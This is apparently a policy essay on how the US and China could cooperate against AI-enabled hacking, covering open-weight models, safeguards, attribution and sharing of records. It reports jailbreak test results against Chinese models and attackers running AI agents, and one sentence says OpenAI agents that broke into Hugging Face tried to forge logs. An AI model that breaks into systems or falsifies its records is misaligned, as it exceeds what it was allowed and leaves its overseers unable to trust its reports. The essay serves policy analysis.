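| Generative AI measures (2023) | Public services that could influence opinion must register and pass a security assessment; providers must act against users who break the law and report them | Exempt developers that don't serve the public in mainland China |
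| Deep synthesis rules (2023) | Services must check users' real identities, for example through a phone number | No service checks a person who runs a downloaded model |
| Cybersecurity Law (2017, amended from 2026) | Nobody may hack, or supply programs made specifically for hacking | A general-purpose model has many lawful uses |

The 2023 measures are strict on paper. If DeepSeek notices that a customer is using its service to break the law, it must warn, restrict or cut off the customer, keep records and tell the authorities. But the government designed the system chiefly to control what chatbots tell people. The national standard for these services lists 31 safety risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights. A company could therefore pass its assessment with a model that reliably avoids forbidden political content but would still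 comply with a request to break into a server.

The Zhuhai hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own servers, so DeepSeek could have cut off the hacker's access. If the account was registered in China, it should have been traceable to a real phone number. Unit 42 mentions no action by DeepSeek. The hacker's automated attacks were aimed at Chinese servers, so Chinese police had their own reason to investigate.

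Chinese developers have safeguards. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangerous behavior. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers rated the safety of their R1 model as moderate by itself and much better with an extra filter. The company runs that filter on its own service, so people who download R1 do not get it.

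Outside tests have produced worse results. In September 2025, America's CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is a US government body and the models are now old, but Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop simulated attacks in July 2026.

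### Models with no account to close

Open-weight models are the biggest gap in these controls. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, have released the weights of leading models.

A criminal who downloads one of the biggest models still needs a lot of hardware to run it. Kimi K3's parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes even if someone compressed them to half a byte each. Just holding the model would take about ten of Nvidia's H200 chips, which cost several hundred thousand dollars in total. Most criminals would have to rent the chips or pay a hosting service, and these companies can close their accounts. The two governments could ask large hosting companies to check customers who run the most capable open models, wherever the models' developers are based.

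That would only partly fix the problem. A company that rents out bare machines may not know what runs on them, and some hosts make money by ignoring complaints. Smaller models are also good enough for many attacks on poorly defended companies.

Developers could also delay releasing a model's weights. Moonshot, for example, could offer a new model only on its own servers for a few months while defenders in both countries used it to find and fix software flaws. Chinese developers would lose some of their appeal to customers who want to run the newest model themselves. But they could still release the weights later, and Beijing is unlikely to accept giving up open release altogether.

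Removing dangerous knowledge before release looks less promising for hacking than for biological threats. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model trained without texts on biological threats was hard to retrain to help with them. Finding a software flaw to exploit takes much the same knowledge as finding one to repair, so a developer could hardly remove that knowledge without making the model worse at programming.

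Washington would also have trouble asking Beijing to restrict open models while encouraging American ones. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan credited open models with "geostrategic value". MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see such pressure as a way to hold back its AI companies. They suggest that the two countries work together on the unsolved problem of building safeguards that users can't easily remove.

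### Bessent's claim about Chinese models

Bessent has given one specific example of an attack using a Chinese model. In October 2026, hackers got into internet-connected refrigeration controls at French supermarkets and let the food spoil. The attacks affected about 700 shops and the public blood service, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denied it. On November 12, Bessent told the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the attack was "the Iranians using a Chinese model", according to International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026).

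Bessent gave no public technical evidence, as Yin (2026) pointed out in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Science and Technology Daily, another Chinese state newspaper, said that French, American and German security agencies had published documents on the attacks without mentioning a Chinese model. The omission doesn't prove Bessent wrong, since an agency may keep such a detail secret. But changing the settings on a poorly protected controller doesn't require AI, so the attacks themselves aren't evidence for his claim.

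His broader point, that people use Chinese models in attacks, is correct. The Zhuhai hacker ran automated attacks with DeepSeek and had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. The hacker tried to break into more than 460 targets, either manually or with AI. According to Unit 42, the automated attempts all failed, but the hacker manually took data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 servers. Unit 42 discovered this because the agent had accidentally exposed the hacker's files on the open internet.

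Later attackers were more successful. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes Chinese-speaking attackers who used Cairn, a free agent program, to get access or data at 10 of at least 19 organizations. The targets included semiconductor, defense and civil society groups, according to Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026).

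None of this is specific to Chinese models. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude, an American model, and Talos found weak safeguards everywhere it looked. Bessent's better argument is that Chinese models have fewer guardrails, which fits CAISI's tests and the Zhuhai hacker's choice of model.

China's Ministry of State Security also took the French attacks seriously. On October 28, two weeks before Bessent's speech, it cited them in warning Chinese companies about their own equipment, and advised strong passwords and less remote access. The two governments could have exchanged information on protecting such equipment without agreeing on whose model, if any, the attackers had used.

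### Labs that "police themselves"

According to the September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, a single anonymous source said the US had suggested that labs in both countries "police themselves" and share information. The White House declined to comment on the talks.

Sharing information could work on a small scale. If OpenAI banned an account for trying to attack Chinese servers, it could send DeepSeek the server addresses, the online nickname and the fingerprints of any malicious files, without a customer's name or the text of the prompts. DeepSeek could then check its own logs and decide for itself whether to act. It should treat the message only as a lead, because an innocent customer may share an address with the attacker. In the Zhuhai case, such a warning might have stopped attacks on Chinese companies with almost no effort from OpenAI.

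Warnings about software flaws would be much riskier. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their own network products to the industry ministry within two days. American researchers say the information then reaches the Ministry of State Security, which could use it for hacking. The rules also forbid anyone in China to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. A Chinese lab that found an unpublished flaw in Windows could therefore warn Microsoft but could not legally tell Anthropic.

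Self-policing is the weaker half because a lab loses money when it cuts off customers and embarrasses itself when it reports a failure. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia, a friendly government, about the Medicare breach. A Chinese lab that discovered its model had been used in an attack on an American hospital would also have to consider Bessent's July threat of sanctions, reported in SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). According to Reuters' source, Washington also wanted to raise the distillation dispute in the same talks, and a lab is unlikely to hand over its logs to a competitor that accuses it of theft.

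The two governments could make it safer for labs to share warnings by promising not to sanction a lab on the basis of a warning it volunteered. They could also start with one kind of case, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals, where no lab would want to defend the customer.

### Hackers who work for both sides of the law

Cooperation becomes difficult when the criminal is useful to a government. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2026) finds that the distinction between state-sponsored hackers and criminals is gradually becoming less clear.

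APT41 is the best-known Chinese example. In 2019, FireEye reported that the group spied for the Chinese state and also robbed video game companies for its own profit, often in the evening and at night. In 2020, US prosecutors charged five Chinese men over intrusions at more than 100 organizations. According to the indictment, one of them boasted that his ties to the Ministry of State Security would protect him "unless something very big happens". Malaysian police arrested two businessmen accused of working with the group, but China did not hand over the five men.

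If Washington warned Beijing about such a person, the police might arrest him, or the ministry might tell him to be more careful. China could have the same doubts about an American company that the White House has authorized to strike foreign targets.

The attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell what kind of hacker is behind an attack. AI agents took control of 85 accounts in four days and copied more than 2,564 personnel records, then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* considers the most likely culprit to be a contractor close to the Chinese state or a patriotic volunteer, with state sponsorship a close second. It also considers a false flag. Only one security company, Dream Security, has so far published an analysis of the evidence. Beijing claims Taiwan, so it would probably refuse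 to treat the case as ordinary crime, whoever was behind it.

### Requests that expose users or sources

A request for help also reveals what the investigators know. If the FBI asks a Chinese provider about an account, Beijing learns which intrusion the Americans have noticed and roughly how far they have traced it. If the account belongs to a state hacker, that is enough warning for the hacker to change tools. The FBI would therefore ask only about gangs it is sure are private, and not about the doubtful cases, which are the most likely to cause a dispute.

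American providers have a different worry, that information they give Beijing could help it jail people for defying censorship. In 2004, Yahoo gave Chinese authorities account information that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had sent a government censorship order abroad. He received a ten-year sentence. Chinese courts also define hacking tools broadly. In 2017, a court in Dongguan used a law against tools for breaking into computers to jail a man for nine months for selling software that gets around internet censorship. If Beijing asked Anthropic for the name of a "hacker", the company would need to know what the person had done.

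The providers could limit this risk by answering only requests that come with evidence of damage, such as encrypted files and a ransom note. They could also cut off an account without saying who owns it, which would stop the attack but leave the attacker free.

### North Korea and the Binance theft

The hardest cases involve other states. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record reported that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI.

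Most of the controls on frontier models would have done little in this case. If Segal is right, the hackers did not need an AI account that a provider could have closed. If the FBI is right that they had a government's approval, they were also not rogue users in the strict sense.

China could still help stop the laundering of the stolen money. In 2020, the United States sanctioned two Chinese men for laundering more than $100 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. But China does not want neighboring North Korea to collapse, and the two have had a defense treaty since 1961. Acting openly on the FBI's finding would mean endorsing an American accusation against an ally. It would be easier for Beijing to arrest launderers without saying who stole the money. China has banned cryptocurrency trading since 2021, so its police could arrest anyone laundering the Binance money there.

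## Which promises could be checked and kept

Action against criminals is one of several promises that American and Chinese experts have proposed. Shortly before the Washington summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published two proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines against AI that attacks nuclear command systems on its own, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

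Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) suggests agreeing on protected categories of infrastructure and drafting voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. She discusses both under misuse by non-state actors, so such a list might not cover the governments' own operations unless those were explicitly included. Singer would start with how to test models for extreme risks. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposes an "AI red phone" and an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat".

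Other Americans would rather not negotiate promises yet. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines only after technical meetings had restored some trust. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said "the short answer is no" when asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He thinks the two sides see the risks too differently and lack the data for such negotiations. These problems are a good reason to avoid promises that nobody could check, but some proposals can be checked fairly easily.

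The table divides the proposals into seven promises and adds an eighth, a duty to keep records and answer requests, which no expert has proposed in quite this form. For each promise, it gives rough judgments of whether each government would gain from keeping it if the other did too, whether the other side would notice a breach, and whether that side could trace the breach to a government.

| Promise | Does each government gain? | Would a breach show? | Could the other side blame a government? |
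|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-enabled attacks on civilian infrastructure in peacetime | Yes, if each may still prepare for war | Damage would; the use of AI might not | Probably for a large attack, in time; often not for a small one |
| No intrusion into nuclear command systems | Yes, but each gives up valuable intelligence | Only if the defender finds the intruder | More easily than elsewhere, because there are fewer suspects |
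| A human decision before any disruptive operation | Yes, at little cost | No | For the attack, perhaps; not for the missing decision |
| Testing of models before release | Yes, even if the other doesn't test | Partly, and more easily for open-weight models | Yes, if the government promised to require tests |
| Notice of incidents | Usually, though reports are embarrassing | Only if the victim finds and traces the agent | Only if the government knew |
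| Preserving agent records and answering requests by a deadline | Yes, except when its own hackers are involved | A late answer would; a false one might not | Yes |
| Joint action against criminals | Yes, except for criminals it finds useful | A refusal to help would; quiet protection would not | Yes for a refusal; rarely for protection |
| Warnings between labs | A little, but the labs bear the cost | Hardly ever | No, unless the government blocked the warning |

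### Power grids and nuclear command

The word "AI-enabled" weakens the infrastructure promise, because a victim can rarely prove which tool an intruder used. A promise not to damage civilian infrastructure by any means would avoid that problem and still cover AI agents. Xiao's negative lists could do the same by naming acts, such as cutting off a city's power, instead of tools.

The promise on nuclear command goes further than the rules Sisson and Jiang propose. As AsiaOne describes them, those rules would stop an AI system from starting an attack on nuclear command, but a person could still order one. Both governments have reason to want a complete ban. Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment writes in a foreword to *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), a joint American and Chinese study, that officials who find an intruder in a strategic network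 can't easily tell whether it is there to get early warning of an attack or to disable their weapons. The officials may assume the worst, he writes, and feel pressure to strike first. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* reports that Chinese experts also think AI-enabled attacks on nuclear infrastructure could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis.

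Criminals have little to gain from a missile command network, so there would be few suspects. Agreeing on which networks the promise covers would be harder. Some satellites and command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An American operator trying to disrupt China's conventional missiles in a war over Taiwan might enter a network that also carried nuclear orders. A list of forbidden networks would prevent that mistake, but it would also show the other side what to attack. The governments could instead name broad categories, such as early-warning satellites, and accept some disputes over what each category includes.

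The two governments would also have to get past an old disagreement about how to begin talks. In 2021, the joint study found that the United States saw little point in talking unless China publicly admitted having offensive cyber capabilities. China wanted the United States to admit that US capabilities were superior and could threaten China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A ban on intrusion could be worded to require neither admission, because a government can promise not to do something without saying that it is able to do it.

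### A human decision that outsiders can't see

If an AI agent shut down a Chinese substation, Chinese investigators might trace the agent to the US military. They still could not tell whether an American officer had approved the shutdown, because only the American command would have evidence of the approval.

The two governments could also mean different things by approval. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Participants at a workshop described in FAS's *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had said humans should control nuclear decisions, but had not agreed on what this means in practice. In hacking, one click could approve attacks on five hundred targets, so a useful definition would cover what the person must know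 before approving an attack, such as the target, the expected damage and how to stop the agent.

Automated defense is a harder case. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake this for an attack and retaliate. Requiring a person to approve every defensive step would be too slow. But the rule could let software act alone inside its owner's networks and require a person to approve any disruptive action in someone else's.

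This promise may be worth making even if no one can check it, because a government that keeps people in charge of its agents protects itself from starting a fight by accident, whatever its rival does. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend this kind of parallel restraint. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) similarly says that mutual interest, rather than mutual trust, has sustained the unofficial dialogue on AI that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

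### Tests, notices and warnings

Attribution is hardly a problem for a promise to test models before release, because a released model normally comes with its developer's name. But the two governments could not check each other equally well. Anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, as the British and American institutes have done, while Chinese testers have no access to Mythos. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the model, and people in Washington can easily read that argument as pressure to hand over American technology.

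The governments could exchange test methods and results without exchanging models. Singer would still have them withhold some information, including how testers get models to disclose sensitive data. There is already some common ground on method. Singer reports that an Anthropic cofounder said the Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks gave results similar to his own company's. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a think tank affiliated with the Chinese state also found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

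American policy makes a shared standard harder to agree on. An executive order from June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but participation is voluntary, and the benchmark for hacking skill is classified, so the two sides could not compare results on it. In a post before the September talks, China's state broadcaster also insisted that any rules must bind American companies and asked whether those companies should face third-party audits. The Center for American Progress points out that an Illinois law will require such audits from January 2028, so Washington could partly meet this demand without conceding anything new.

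Independent testing would help with incident notices too. Participants in exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* found that governments could not confidently assess a risk from the developer's account alone. Without agreed thresholds, they also spent their time debating what they were facing. Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss a few incidents, including public ones, before negotiating what each must disclose.

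The promise that labs will warn each other is the weakest of the eight. If OpenAI saw an attack on a Chinese hospital and said nothing, DeepSeek would probably never know there had been anything to report. The governments could still encourage such warnings, but neither could judge the other's good faith by the lack of one.

### Keeping records and answering requests

Under the other promises on attacks, a victim must find out who attacked it before it can complain of a breach. Under a promise to help investigations, each government would have AI companies on its territory keep certain records, and would answer the other's questions about an intrusion by a deadline. If a government missed the deadline, both sides would know, and the victim could complain of a breach even if nobody knew who had carried out the intrusion.

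Some existing proposals come close to a duty to answer requests. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing body that would set procedures for notices and hold consultations after an incident. Its model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel for technical facts, with no discussion of blame. Clearly hostile incidents that investigators have attributed to a state would go through other channels. A duty to answer requests would be stricter than either proposal, and it would have to apply before anyone knew whether a state was involved.

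Suppose the agent in the Ohio power company had run on a Chinese provider's servers. Washington would send Beijing the times of the intrusion, the address of the rented server in Singapore and a distinctive passage from the network plans the agent had read. Within two days, Beijing would confirm that the provider had preserved any matching records. Within ten more days, it would report whether there was a match and, if so, when the account was opened, when it was active and whether the provider had closed it. At this stage, Beijing would not have to hand over the customer's name or the prompts.

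A promise to preserve data should come first because it requires no judgment about guilt. Under the Budapest convention on cybercrime, one member can already ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days and decide later whether to request the contents. China isn't a member, but the procedure would be easy to copy.

The separation would also help with the Chinese delays that have undermined other channels. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". If Xi approved the procedure in advance, an official could order a company to save its logs without waiting for a decision on each case.

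The records also have to exist when the request arrives. The Ohio engineers found their intruder six weeks after the intrusion. A provider that deleted prompts after 30 days, as Anthropic does with Mythos by default, would have deleted the relevant ones about 12 days before then. The two governments would therefore need to agree on a minimum retention period, perhaps 90 days. Customers would object to companies storing their confidential work for longer. A provider could limit the harm by keeping account details, session times and digital fingerprints of what the agent read for 90 days, and deleting the full text sooner.

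Both governments would gain from this in most cases. In the Wuhan case, Beijing could have asked on the first day about the rented servers in Virginia. The hosting company would have led American officials to the AI company, which didn't yet know where its agents had gone. Washington could then have explained the intrusion before Beijing concluded that the US military was responsible.

The difficulty comes when the government that receives a request is also behind the attack. It could send a useless reply on time, saying that it had found no records, that it was still investigating or that the matter touched on national security.

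Even so, Washington could learn something from a pattern of empty replies. Suppose a fifth of the attacks it asks about are Chinese state operations, and Beijing gives a useful answer in only 20% of those cases but in 90% of the others. If Washington gets no useful answer about an attack, the chance that it was a state operation rises from 20% to 67%. American investigators could use that to decide which attacks to examine more closely, though it wouldn't prove that the state was responsible.

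This works only if Beijing usually gives useful answers. If it did so in half of the cases that did not involve its agencies, an empty reply would raise the chance that they were involved to only 29%. A government with something to hide could therefore gain by responding slowly to every request. The governments would need to review the overall record regularly, as their ministers were supposed to do under the 2015 pledge, and treat a low rate of useful answers as a breach in itself.

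A clever government might instead send false but believable answers. If Beijing did so often enough to appear helpful in 70% of cases involving its own agencies and 90% of other cases, there would be a 43% probability that an empty reply concerned a state operation. Washington could catch some false answers by holding back evidence. If the Ohio engineers had the times of 400 commands, Washington could send 200 and check the reply against the other 200, which genuine records should match and invented ones would not. But this wouldn't expose a provider that returned the real commands with a false account attached.

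Evidence from the victim can also be wrong. The Jerusalem Post reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to forge logs. Companies on both sides should therefore store copies of their records where an agent can't alter them.

The requests themselves are open to abuse. Beijing could describe a dissident as a hacker, or send thousands of questions to learn what American companies record. Either government could ask about its own operation to find out whether the other had noticed it. Several limits would help:

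- a cap on the number of requests each month;
- a requirement to include part of the victim's own logs;
- a restriction to intrusions into agreed kinds of infrastructure;
- no names or prompts without a separate legal request.

These limits would not remove the problem of secret operations. The NSA would not let a company confirm that one of its accounts had been used to break into a Chinese ministry, and the Ministry of State Security would surely do the same. Both governments would insist on a right to refuse on national security grounds. The agreement could allow this but require them to declare each refusal openly, so that each side could count the other's. A government would attract suspicion if it refused only when the victim was a power company.

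The largest gap is technical, because no provider would have anything to preserve if a spy agency ran an open-weight model on its own computers. The promise would work best against criminals, contractors and runaway agents, though ruling them out as suspects would also help investigate state attacks.

### Who could carry a promise out

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, meaning that the people who know how to test advanced models are usually not the officials who can give orders. Even a promise both presidents wanted could fail for this reason.

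In Washington, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily and it can't stop a release. It also has little political protection. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Bessent has the president's backing, but his department has little experience with AI and he has only a small staff for the talks. The NSA has skill and influence, but Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the early rounds, and the NSA is also one of the agencies that a promise would restrain.

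China divides the work similarly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) assesses AI services before release, the Ministry of Public Security investigates cybercrime, and the Ministry of State Security and the army handle intelligence and military risks. The foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate, but they can't tell those agencies what to do. China's nearest counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions that doesn't test models itself. One of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for a US agency.

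A promise to stay out of power grids or nuclear command systems would therefore need orders from the two presidents to their military and intelligence agencies. Asia Society points to Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who holds posts on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace. The presence of someone like Cai at the talks would suggest that Beijing was willing to discuss what its own hackers do. However, MacCarthy and Schonander worry that his presence would make a technical exchange more political.

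They trace the failure of the 2024 talks to such a mismatch, with American technical experts facing Chinese diplomats. Asia Society blames a lack of technical capacity and authority on both sides, and describes the American delegates as generalists too. The two accounts differ on the American delegates' expertise, but both suggest that a testing agreement needs people who run tests as well as people who can approve the results.

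Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing the State Department and CAISI with China's foreign ministry and the CAC to handle incident notices. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are more likely to stop when relations worsen. The State Department already runs the American side of the nuclear notification system.

The police would be better suited to handle requests for records. American law lets the authorities require a communications provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order, although the law may not cover every AI service. China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, but the logs need not include prompts. The US Justice Department and China's Ministry of Public Security both employ investigators who can read such records, and the two agencies have worked together on drug cases. CAISI and the CAC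 could advise them on how the models work.

The police are not neutral either. The people US prosecutors charged in the i-Soon case include two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, and the FBI investigates Chinese spies as well as criminals. Each agency would sometimes receive a request about its own side's work. The requests would have to go through a small office that keeps its own count of requests and replies, so that an investigator with something to hide could not discard one unnoticed.

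Such an office might also last longer than the talks that created it. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, and a crisis hotline can sit unused for years. Elmgren and Koh want their channel to carry routine messages so that people stay used to it. Weekly requests about ordinary break-ins would serve that purpose, and each office would learn how quickly the other replies before having to ask about a break-in at a power grid.
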